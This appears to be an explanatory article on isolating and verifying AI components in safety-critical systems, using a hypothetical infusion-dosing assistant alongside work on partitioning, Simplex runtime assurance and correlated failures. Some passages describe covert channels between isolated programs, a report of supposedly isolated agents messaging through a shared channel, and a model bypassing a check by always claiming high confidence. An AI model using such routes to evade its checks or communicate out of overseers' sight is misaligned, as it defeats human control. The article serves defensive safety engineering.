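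IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, sorts software into three classes by how badly a failure could injure someone. For the most serious class, manufacturers must identify where they need to segregate software items to control risk, and explain how they will make the segregation effective. The standard gives separate processors as an example but allows other methods. This rule is the closest match for the dosing assistant. To justify developing the log less rigorously than the checker, the manufacturer would have to show that a fault in the log can't contribute to a harmful dose.

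Chemical plants and refineries usually separate whole systems. One system keeps temperatures and pressures at their normal values, and another shuts the process down when they become dangerous. IEC 61511 requires the control system to be separate enough that it can't compromise the shutdown system, unless engineers also build the control system to the safety standard. Shared sensors and valves are also a concern. If both systems use the same valve and it sticks open, the control system loses control of the flow just when the shutdown system has to stop it. A hospital that followed this practice would give the pump a separate cutoff with its own flow sensor.

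The automotive rule lets manufacturers save hardware, but they then need evidence about everything the programs share. Under the process-industry rule, companies use more equipment, so they need less of this evidence. Separate equipment can still fail from a common cause, such as a power cut.

### Wrong values that arrive correctly

Suppose the model should propose 5 milligrams per hour but writes 50. It writes the number to its own buffer, in the right format and within its slot, so the memory hardware doesn't block it and the checker receives exactly what the model wrote. Rushby stated that partitioning prevents a faulty component from affecting the computations or communications of the others, but the component can still send them wrong data or do its own job wrongly.

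Partitioning therefore does not change the dosing assistant's rate of one undetected harmful dose in 2,000. But the calculation behind that rate assumes that the checker runs on every dose with the right table of limits, and partitioning helps justify that assumption.

Learned components routinely produce wrong values. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that designers must allow for this. A camera system that labels a pedestrian as a shadow can still send that label to the braking software on time and uncorrupted.

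The receiving program can reject some bad values if they arrive with more information. Rushby's 1999 report describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz to send each measurement with an expiry time. Suppose an engine's oil temperature changes by at most 1% of its range per second, and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%. An accurate reading then stays valid for half a second, and the receiver can reject older readings without any engine-specific logic. But an expiry time doesn't help the receiver detect a value that was wrong from the start, such as a patient's weight that a nurse mistyped.

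Failures can also bypass the interface. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby gives the example of Concorde's tyres. In normal operation they affected the rest of the aircraft through the wheels and the heat they gave off after take-off, but a disintegrating tyre could puncture the fuel tanks in the wing. No description of the normal interface would have included that danger. In the bedside computer, a model that ran continuously might drain the battery or overheat the case, and the checker would stop even though nothing had interfered with its memory or time slots.

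### Caches, memory buses and AI accelerators

The example schedule relies on times engineers measured in testing, but shared hardware can change those times. For example, the model and the checker may share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. After the model fills the cache with its own numbers, the checker may have to fetch its dose limits from the slower main memory. This makes the checker take longer, even though the model has not altered any of the checker's data.

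Rushby reported in 1999 that worst-case times twice as long as the average were "not uncommon", because of how processors speed up memory access. If the checker's 12 ms were an average, its worst case at that ratio would be 24 ms, which is longer than its 20 ms slot. The kernel would interrupt the checker at the end of the slot. This would protect the model from the overrun, but the checker would miss its deadline and the dose would go unchecked in that cycle.

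Most modern chips have several cores, so partitions can run at the same time and may compete for a shared cache and for the memory bus, the connection to main memory. Giving a partition a time slot on one core does not limit the memory traffic from other cores. Learned models are likely to produce a lot of this traffic because they read large tables of weights to compute each output.

AI accelerators, which are processors designed for the arithmetic in learned models, often read and write main memory directly rather than through the main processor. Rushby warned that on some computers this direct access bypasses the memory management unit, so a faulty program could instruct a device to overwrite another partition's memory. The small British kernel avoided the problem by banning direct access. Rushby's later report suggests restricting the addresses that the device can use, or giving it a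 separate bus. Many current processors include a unit that checks these addresses, but engineers still have to configure it correctly.

Even with address checks, a calculation already under way on the accelerator may continue after the kernel interrupts the model at 70 ms, slowing the orchestrator's access to memory. With fixed slots, Rushby would allow a transfer only if the partition now running had started it. The accelerator then couldn't load weights during half of each cycle in the example, so the hospital would lose much of its benefit.

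A less strict method is to give each partition a quota of processor time or memory traffic and have the kernel pause it when the quota runs out. But Rushby pointed out that a faulty program might use its quota in many short bursts, each of which forces the kernel to switch partitions and disturbs the cache. He suggested counting the overhead of each switch against the quota of the program that caused it.

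Giving the dosing assistant's checker its own small processor would probably be simpler, since the checker does little more than look up a limit. The two processors would still need a connection, and a faulty processor could flood it with messages. Aircraft engineers call this a "babbling idiot" failure. One remedy is a separate guard, with its own clock and copy of the transmission schedule, that lets each processor send only in its assigned time slots.

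### Isolating software agents

Software agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. They usually run on ordinary servers, where engineers isolate them with separate processes, credentials and network rules. If the dosing model and the checker run as separate processes under separate user accounts, one can crash without stopping the other, and the model can't edit the checker's files. Limits on processor time and memory stop the model from using all of the server's resources, though they rarely give the timing guarantees of a fixed schedule.

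Credentials determine what each process can do to other systems. If the model and the checker both hold the password for the pump, the model can send a dose without the checker's approval, even if the two have separate memory. The hospital could instead have the pump accept only doses that carry the checker's digital signature. The model would then need permission only to read the current patient's record.

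Network rules should block every connection a component doesn't need. Two agents with no direct connection can still communicate through any service that both can write to and read from, such as a log or a file store. Rushby describes how two programs can communicate without reading each other's files. If a computer rejects duplicate file names, one program can create files with agreed names, and another can receive the message by trying to create the same files and seeing which attempts fail.

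In 1999 Rushby thought that designers of aircraft partitioning didn't need to worry much about secret messages of this kind, because they require the sender and receiver to cooperate, and ordinary software faults are very unlikely to cause that. That reasoning is much weaker for agents that can plan and write to one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages through a shared channel.

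Engineers therefore have to test isolation instead of inferring it from a diagram. The hospital could replace the model with a program that deliberately overruns its time slot, writes outside its memory and fills every buffer it can reach. If the partitioning works, the checker's answers and timing should not change. Testers should also use each agent's account to try the connections that the rules forbid and to look for places where two agents can both write data. They should repeat these tests whenever someone adds a shared service.

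A certificate of compliance does not replace such tests. Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, quotes a warning that compliance with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) count the mechanisms that enforce an architecture among the hardest engineering challenges in computer science, and advise developers to use well-tried products instead of writing their own.

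Tests can't cover everything. Rushby observed that it is generally much harder to show that software has no unintended effects than to show that it does its job. A small change in conditions can also make software behave quite differently, so a hundred failed attempts to break the isolation are little evidence that the next one will fail. He therefore wanted mathematical proof for the kernel as well as tests. But a proof relies on an accurate description of the processor, and he noted reports of processors with undocumented faults that let an ordinary program halt the whole machine.

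## A verifier that gates an untrusted generator

Partitioning does not stop a model from writing 50 when it should write 5. The hospital can have a verifier check each value, or it can improve the model until it rarely makes such errors. Most builders do some of both, but researchers disagree about which should support the claim that the system is safe.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, contrast "safe AI", in which developers try to make the model itself trustworthy, with "safe use of AI", in which engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. They recommend the second. They consider aligning opaque models intractable, and think attempts to make them trustworthy typically provide "little credible assurance".

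Part of their reasoning is that engineers don't understand learned components well enough to rely on anything but tests. In their 2024 report on dependability, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another n without failing. Engineers would need about 115,000 years to show by testing alone that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, the target for catastrophic failures in airliners. Training a language model further doesn't solve this, because the model has a huge number of defects that are each rare.

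The argument is weaker for less demanding targets, where Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing might contribute enough assurance. The model is also worth improving because a verifier that rejects a bad dose can't supply a good one, so a hospital with a poor model and a perfect checker would keep sending patients to the pharmacist.

Some verifiers need AI themselves. The verifier for a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can check the drone's position with an ordinary navigation system, but a self-driving car's verifier has to know where the pedestrians are, which is difficult without machine learning. Engineers can therefore choose a simple verifier that they can assure but that may brake too abruptly or too often, or a more capable one that they can't assure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using both in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station has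 a control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety, but the limitation system makes disruptive and expensive shutdowns rarer. Similarly, a better model would reduce the number of doses that the hospital's checker has to reject.

Outside checking is hardest for tasks where nobody can specify a correct answer, such as research or correspondence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this, and also that a model can do harm by succeeding at its task, for example by giving a malicious user accurate instructions for making a biological weapon. A verifier that checked only whether the instructions were correct would pass them. Protection then depends much more on what the model will refuse to do, or on another model that judges its output.

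Bloomfield and Rushby's argument supports basing the case for safety on a check wherever engineers can write a dependable one, and improving the model so that the check rejects its outputs less often. They go further at the end of the paper and urge people to stop trying to align AI models. Yet in the same paper they call internal tuning "welcome and necessary".

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha helped develop in the 1990s. It pairs a complex, high-performing controller that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. Sha summed up the principle in the title of a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

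Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks the order in one pass. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever does the fast sorting, even a person working by hand.

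Sorting is unusual because a simple test can show that an answer is right. There is usually no way to tell whether a flight-control command is the right one, so Simplex checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command is carried out. Sha's design accepts commands that pass this test, even though they may not be the right ones.

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, describe a cycle that a decision module repeats at fixed intervals:

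1. It reads the state of the system and the command that the complex controller proposes.
2. It calculates every state that the command could produce before the next check.
3. It accepts the command if none of these states is harmful and the simple controller could recover from any state possible at the end of the interval.
4. Otherwise it gives control to the simple controller.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a version of the dosing assistant adjusts an infusion every two minutes and estimates the drug level in the patient's blood. A level above 10 is harmful. The fallback is a low fixed rate that a pharmacist has approved for this patient. After a switch to the fallback, drug that the pump has already delivered can raise the level by up to 1, so 9 is the highest level at which switching is sure to keep it from exceeding 10.

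| Check | Level now | Highest level before the next check if the proposal runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.4 | Accept |
| 2 | 7.4 | 8.6 | Accept |
| 3 | 8.6 | 9.5 | Switch to fallback |

At the third check the patient is in no danger, and even the proposed rate would keep the level below 10 for the next two minutes. But by then the level could be 9.5, and it could still reach 10.5 even if the checker switched immediately. If the checker switches now, the level peaks at 9.6 or less. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time.

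The proof that the cycle works assumes that the system starts in a state from which the fallback can recover. Each accepted command leaves the system in another such state, so the fallback can always take over at the next check. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller chose its commands.

The proof depends on the rest of the design. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time. Partitioning provides both. Yang and colleagues also assume reliable hardware, so their proof doesn't cover a pump that ignores the command to slow down. The fallback needs attention too. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

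The checker must also overestimate what could go wrong, since it can't calculate every possible future exactly. If its estimate at the second check were 9.1 instead of 8.6, it would switch even though the proposal was safe. Yang and colleagues note that such loose estimates cause unnecessary switches. More accurate calculations can reduce these switches, but they may take longer than the interval between checks.

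Hobbs and colleagues treat Simplex as one type of runtime assurance, which monitors an unverified component during operation and intervenes when necessary. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, a shield similarly blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state, often during training as well as in use. A control-barrier filter uses a mathematical function to mark the boundary of the safe states. It typically changes a command only as much as needed to keep the system inside that boundary, instead of switching to a fallback. At the third check, such a filter would lower the proposed rate just enough to keep the level from passing 9.

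### Retries and a 5% error rate

The Simplex cycle checks one proposal at a time. Systems built on language models often request another proposal after a rejection, or generate many candidates and use one that passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines how these practices affect a verifier's error rate. The paper is a draft preprint that offers proofs but no experiments.

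In their main example, the verifier tests each candidate against a separate noisy measurement, and wrongly accepts an unsafe candidate 5% of the time. The generator submits candidates until the verifier accepts one. If every candidate is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that the verifier accepts one of k candidates is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This probability is 40% for 10 candidates and 92% for 50. The generator only has to keep producing different proposals, even if it isn't trying to deceive the verifier.

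The chance of at least one error across k candidates depends on how the errors are related. If the verifier errs on every candidate or on none, the chance stays at 5%. In the worst case, where no two errors occur together, it is k times 5%, which reaches 100% at 20 candidates. Wan and colleagues conclude that a 5% error rate for each candidate isn't a 5% error rate for the system, unless someone limits the retries or adjusts the test for them.

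For the dosing assistant, suppose that the orchestrator allows three attempts. Suppose also that a model that proposes a harmful dose for a patient keeps proposing harmful doses for that patient, and that the checker's errors are independent. The rate of undetected harmful doses becomes

0.01 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 0.0014

or about one in 700 instead of one in 2,000. If the second and third attempts were harmful only 1% of the time, like other proposals, the rate would barely change. Retries are therefore most dangerous for the patients whom the model understands least.

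### Guarantees that do not depend on the generator

Wan and colleagues propose that the verifier certify a whole set of actions instead of testing each proposal. It works out which doses are safe for the patient, say 2 to 6 milligrams per hour, and permits only those. An unsafe dose can then be given only if the permitted set contains one. If the chance of this is 1%, the chance of giving an unsafe dose is at most 1%, whether the model makes one proposal or fifty.

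They also prove the converse. If a permitted set contains one unsafe action, some possible generator will choose it. So a guarantee that covers every generator must limit the chance that the set contains an unsafe action.

This is a demanding requirement. Suppose the hospital's dose table ignores kidney function, and the upper part of the permitted range is unsafe for the 8% of patients with weak kidneys. The current model may nearly always choose lower doses for these patients, so the overall rate of undetected harmful doses could still be one in 2,000. But a guarantee that holds for any model would have to count the check as failing for all 8% of patients. To get a useful guarantee, the hospital would have to include kidney function in the dose limits.

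The guarantee also requires a no-bypass rule: the generator must have no route to the equipment except through the check. If the proposed action is in the permitted set, the system carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback runs. A model that had access to the pump's password would break this rule. So would a shortcut that skipped the check whenever the model reported high confidence, because a model that always reported high confidence would never be checked. The model may suggest a narrower set, since removing permitted actions can't make the set unsafe.

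With these conditions, Wan and colleagues limit the probability of violating the safety requirement at any point in a run of T decisions:

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here α₁ is the largest chance that the permitted set contains an unsafe action at the first decision, α₂ is the same for the second, and so on. The last term, η, is the remaining risk from the design, such as the chance that the fallback doesn't work as the engineers proved it would. If every permitted set is safe and the design holds, each action is either safe or a working fallback. A violation therefore requires an unsafe permitted set or a design failure, so its chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances of these failures.

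Suppose an infusion involves 48 hourly decisions, each with a risk of one in 10,000, and the design risk is one in 1,000. The upper limit on the total risk is 0.0048 + 0.001 = 0.0058, or about one in 170. This limit grows with the number of decisions, so even a small risk per decision may be too high for a long treatment.

The sum has no term for the generator, so the hospital could replace the model, even halfway through an infusion, and the limit would still hold. But if the safety requirement covers only overdoses, the formula does not protect against a worse model that leaves patients on the fallback more often.

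The α terms must also hold for every possible generator, which is hard to show. Suppose the hospital calibrated its estimate of the blood level while the old model changed doses slowly. A new model that changes them quickly could put patients in conditions where the estimate is wrong, and the old α values would no longer apply. Wan and colleagues give the same warning about some statistical methods calibrated on one system's behaviour. Their proof is also limited to a single verifier controlling a single route to the equipment.

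One recommended design makes the check a fixed calculation, so that the only statistical risk comes from estimating the system's state. That estimate has to be right about every measurement at once. If a system uses 13 measurements, each with an independent 95% chance of lying within its stated range, the chance that all of them do is 51%.

### When safe and unsafe patients look alike

A verifier can't permit only the right actions if it lacks the information that distinguishes them from the wrong ones. Suppose two patients have identical records, but one has kidney damage that the latest blood test didn't detect. A dose of 8 milligrams per hour is right for the patient with healthy kidneys and harmful for the other. The verifier receives the same information about both, so if it permits the dose for 95% of patients like the first, it also permits it for 95% of patients like the second. It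 can't block more of the harmful doses without blocking more of the right ones.

Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

In this formula, α is the chance that the verifier permits an unsafe action in the dangerous case, and β is the chance that it refuses the useful action in the safe case. δ measures how well the available observations distinguish the two cases, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they can always be told apart. Suppose a better blood test raises δ to 0.6 and the hospital still wants to refuse the dose to only 5% of healthy patients. The verifier must then wrongly permit the dose for at least 35% of the patients for whom it is unsafe, whatever rule it applies to the same observations.

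The hospital could still exclude patients without a recent, more accurate kidney test, so that the dangerous case never reaches the checker. Or it could permit only doses that are safe for both kinds of patient, and use the fallback if there are none. Better measurements would let the checker permit more doses, so spending money on a blood test might help more patients than spending it on a better model.

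### Evidence from aircraft

The clearest evidence that such systems can save lives comes from a case in which the untrusted component was a person. F-16 fighters have an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor called on him three times to recover. The system took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

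This case shows that the mechanism works in a real emergency, but we can't infer from one rescue how often the system intervenes unnecessarily. Fighter pilots often fly fast and low on purpose, so a system that acts early will interrupt manoeuvres the pilot could have completed. If it acts late, it may not prevent a crash.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, call some existing systems disruptive because they take control away completely and may abandon the pilot's task. Their alternative, Guardrails, uses control-barrier theory to intervene gradually. It repeatedly simulates the aircraft starting a recovery manoeuvre immediately and calculates how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit. While that margin is large, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As it shrinks, the system mixes in more of the recovery manoeuvre, until it fully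 replaces the pilot's commands.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In 14 scenarios over five flights, Guardrails enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and position, separately and in combination. The researchers report that the aircraft stayed within all the limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. They believe this was the first use of a control-barrier method on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft.

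The tests are impressive as engineering, but they covered only 14 scenarios. Even if these had been a random sample of flights, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, at the 95% confidence level. All the flights had a human pilot, so they don't test the system with an AI controller, which may make different kinds of errors. They also provide weak evidence about nuisance interventions, because intervention is always necessary when the pilot is trying to break a limit. Weeks of ordinary flying would better test how often the system intervenes unnecessarily.

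A verifier with few nuisance interventions may also miss whole classes of danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

When harmful outputs are rare, unnecessary interventions are hard to avoid. Suppose the dosing assistant's checker wrongly rejects 2% of harmless doses. If 100 of 10,000 proposed doses are harmful and the checker stops 95 of them, it also stops 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About two thirds of the referrals are then unnecessary, and a pharmacist who has seen many of these may start approving referrals without much thought. Tighter limits would stop more harmful doses but also cause more unnecessary referrals.

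### Checks on structured outputs and free text

A sound check never accepts an output that breaks the rule it tests. Sha's test of a sorted list is sound, and so is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A dose limit can be sound too, but it guarantees only that the dose is within the limit. In all these cases, the output has a precise form and must satisfy a precisely stated rule.

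Free text rarely meets these conditions. A program can check that an answer isn't empty, that it names a person in response to a "who" question, and that the name appears in a retrieved document. It can't easily check whether the document supports the answer. The usual alternative is to check this with another language model, but that check isn't sound, and the second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

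Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, compared the two kinds of check in a small pilot study. They gave an agent running Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Without checks, the agent answered none, and every run continued until it reached a limit on steps or text. With simple programmed checks and some controls on repeated actions, it answered eight out of ten and declined the other two.

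Adding a model as judge made little difference. Across all the versions Afoud and Wu tried, the programmed checks rejected 24 outputs, and in eight cases the agent then produced a different answer that passed. The judge rejected three outputs and prompted one such correction. In that case, the agent had submitted a placeholder as its answer, which Afoud and Wu could later detect with three lines of code. They suggest using a judge during development and turning the errors it keeps catching into programmed checks.

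These results call for a lot of caution. The ten answers came from only five questions, each run twice with identical results, so eight correct answers out of ten means four questions out of five. Afoud and Wu also point out that the unchecked agent lacked the controls on repeated actions, and those controls alone might explain why the checked agent stopped getting stuck. The study included 47 runs, too few for any statistical conclusion.

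No version of the agent gave a confident wrong final answer, so the study couldn't test whether the checks would catch one. In one failed run, the agent named the wrong man when it needed to identify an Italian navigator, then used that name in the next step and arrived at James Cook. Each intermediate answer passed every check because it was the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. In informal trials with larger models, the agent did give fluent wrong answers, and the judge rejected some that had passed every programmed check. The balance between the judge and the programmed checks may therefore be quite different for the stronger models that most developers would choose.

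Developers can check more of a model's output if they require it to record each proposed action in a structured form. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) suggests this for models that advise operators of chemical plants. The model must state the proposed action, its diagnosis, its evidence, its authority and how operators could reverse the action. Programmed rules then check whether the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the model has assessed the danger correctly, the model is allowed to take the action, and the physical consequences are acceptable. The white paper describes the method and two example plants, a reactor and a distillation column, but reports no results for any model.

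An action that fails any of these five checks gets no overall score, so a good explanation can't compensate for a forbidden action. The method also evaluates the diagnosis separately from the action. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend something that relies on a faulty sensor or exceeds the model's authority. A model that can't identify the fault may still act correctly by asking an operator to take over, which is the required response in one of the distillation-column cases.

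The dosing assistant could use a similar record. A checker can test "6 milligrams per hour for the next two hours, based on today's weight and kidney test", but it can do little with "consider increasing the infusion gently". It can compare the dose with a limit, look up the date of the kidney test and confirm that the model is allowed to propose doses for this ward. It can't assess whether the model's written reasons are good. It can apply only the rules the hospital has given it, and it will give the same verdict every time, whether or not the limit is right. Misra and colleagues warn similarly that an incomplete procedure or an incorrect safety limit in their description of a plant can produce a misleading verdict.

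## Whether generator and verifier fail independently

The estimate of one undetected harmful dose in 2,000 assumes that the checker misses 5% of the model's harmful doses, whatever caused them. Suppose instead that 30% of the harmful doses come from a wrong body weight in the patient's record. The checker reads the same record, so it calculates its limit from the wrong weight. It misses all of these doses and still misses 5% of the others.

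Of 10,000 proposed doses, 100 are harmful. All 30 that come from a wrong weight reach patients, and so do 5% of the other 70, which is 3.5 on average. The total is 33.5, or about one undetected harmful dose per 300 proposed.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, where several components fail from one shared cause. The hospital could easily overlook it when testing the checker alone. Suppose that 30 of its 10,000 patients have the wrong weight on record, and testers give the checker one harmful dose for every patient. It misses about 5.3% of these doses, close to the expected 5%. But the model's own harmful doses are concentrated on those 30 patients.

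### Inputs that everyone finds difficult

Components can also fail together without sharing any data. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model of several teams writing programs for the same task without communicating. The difficulty of an input x is the chance, θ(x), that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it.

Because the teams work separately, the chance that two programs both fail on a given input is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

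P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over inputs. The last step holds because variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates.

Suppose each program fails on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally difficult, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000. But if all the failures occur among the hardest tenth of inputs, each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of those, and two programs fail together on one input in 1,000. Once the first program has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing is 10%.

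Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to components built in different ways, which may find different inputs difficult:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for A also tend to be difficult for B. It is negative if B does best where A does worst, in which case they fail together less often than two independent components would.

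This form suits a generator and a verifier, which do different jobs. Here θ_A is the chance that the model proposes a harmful dose for a patient, and θ_B is the chance that the checker would miss one. In the example with 30 wrong weights, the product of the averages is about 0.0005 and the covariance is about 0.0028. Five sixths of the undetected harm comes from the covariance, which the hospital can't find by measuring each component separately. But it can try to make the covariance negative. If the hospital knows that the model does badly for patients with weak kidneys, it can make the checker especially strict for them.

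### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the programs vote on each result. If each program fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, a given pair fails together only once in a million runs.

Advocates drew bold conclusions from such calculations. Several proposed testing two programs by comparing their outputs on huge numbers of inputs, without working out the right answers. It was even suggested that developers could buy mail-order programs from hobbyists. The Airbus A310 already used two different programs to control its slats and flaps.

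Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether the failures were independent. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It decides by evaluating 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

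Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million more inputs and compared its 241 results for each input with those of a reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But there were 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed, and two on which eight failed. To compare this with independence, Knight and Leveson calculated

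z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation = 100.51

This value implies that about 126 such inputs would be expected if the failures were independent. Under independence, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time.

Some pairs of programs had strongly correlated failures. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 936. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

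Many of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the answer after rounding. Others, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the task were hardest, their answers were "surprisingly similar", as we would expect if the difficulty comes largely from the problem itself.

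The experiment used student programmers and one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs. They rejected the assumption of independence for this problem but didn't claim that N-version programming never works.

### The critics and the reply

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the results. The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and three of his former students. They mainly claimed that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They cited a UCLA experiment with programs in six languages, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical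 pair.

Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because programs can fail on the same input through different faults. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. Its specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom to differ. Testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults, two of which were an identical pair. The sample is very small, but the result fits the idea that shared faults survive testing better than others, perhaps because test writers make the same mistakes as programmers.

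A separate NASA experiment also supports the reply. It used 20 programs developed by a process close to UCLA's, and the group that analysed them, which included one of the critics, found that the failures weren't independent. The critics may still be right that a better process reduces shared faults, but nobody in the dispute had compared two processes on the same problem.

One of the former students, Mark Joseph, argued, more relevantly for verifiers, that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors. If they all fail differently, the system can detect this and give no result. Knight and Leveson counted giving no result as a failure too, because voting is meant to keep the system working.

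Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe alternative. The dosing assistant can refer a patient to a pharmacist, so a disagreement between its components does much less harm than an overdose they both accept. An aircraft has no comparable option, because it can't stop in mid-air while someone investigates a disagreement.

Voting did help in the original experiment. A single program failed in 0.07% of tests on average, and a group of three failed in 0.004%. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed in only about 0.0001%.

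### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, and asked each model for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. In a further million tests, 27 of these programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

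Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this error would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

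Within each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs. The Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions, so those 419 inputs are almost certainly the ones where the circle error changes the result.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed.

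But a vote corrects an error only if most of the group avoids it. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs having the circle error. If so, a randomly chosen program would have a 37.5% chance of containing it. A group of three would have a 31% chance of including at least two such programs, and their shared wrong answer would win the vote on all 419 inputs. Voting would therefore reduce this error's contribution to the average only from about 157 failures to 131, and those 131 are nearly all the failures that remain after voting. Most of the improvement came from outvoting the single worst program, which accounted for 218 of the original average of 387 failures.

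Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results are good evidence that voting removes isolated errors, which is more useful now that agents can write extra versions cheaply. However, the replication used the same specification as the 1986 experiment, so we still don't know how far either result extends to other tasks. It also included only one program from each combination of tool, model and language, so another run would probably change the exact counts.

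### Language models that make the same mistakes

The verifier in an AI system may be another language model that judges the generator's output. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a larger dataset with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

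More accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for models that shared a developer or a basic design. Some of this agreement may come from wrong options that would look plausible to anyone. But if the generator and verifier both favor the same wrong answer, the verifier will miss the error, whatever the reason.

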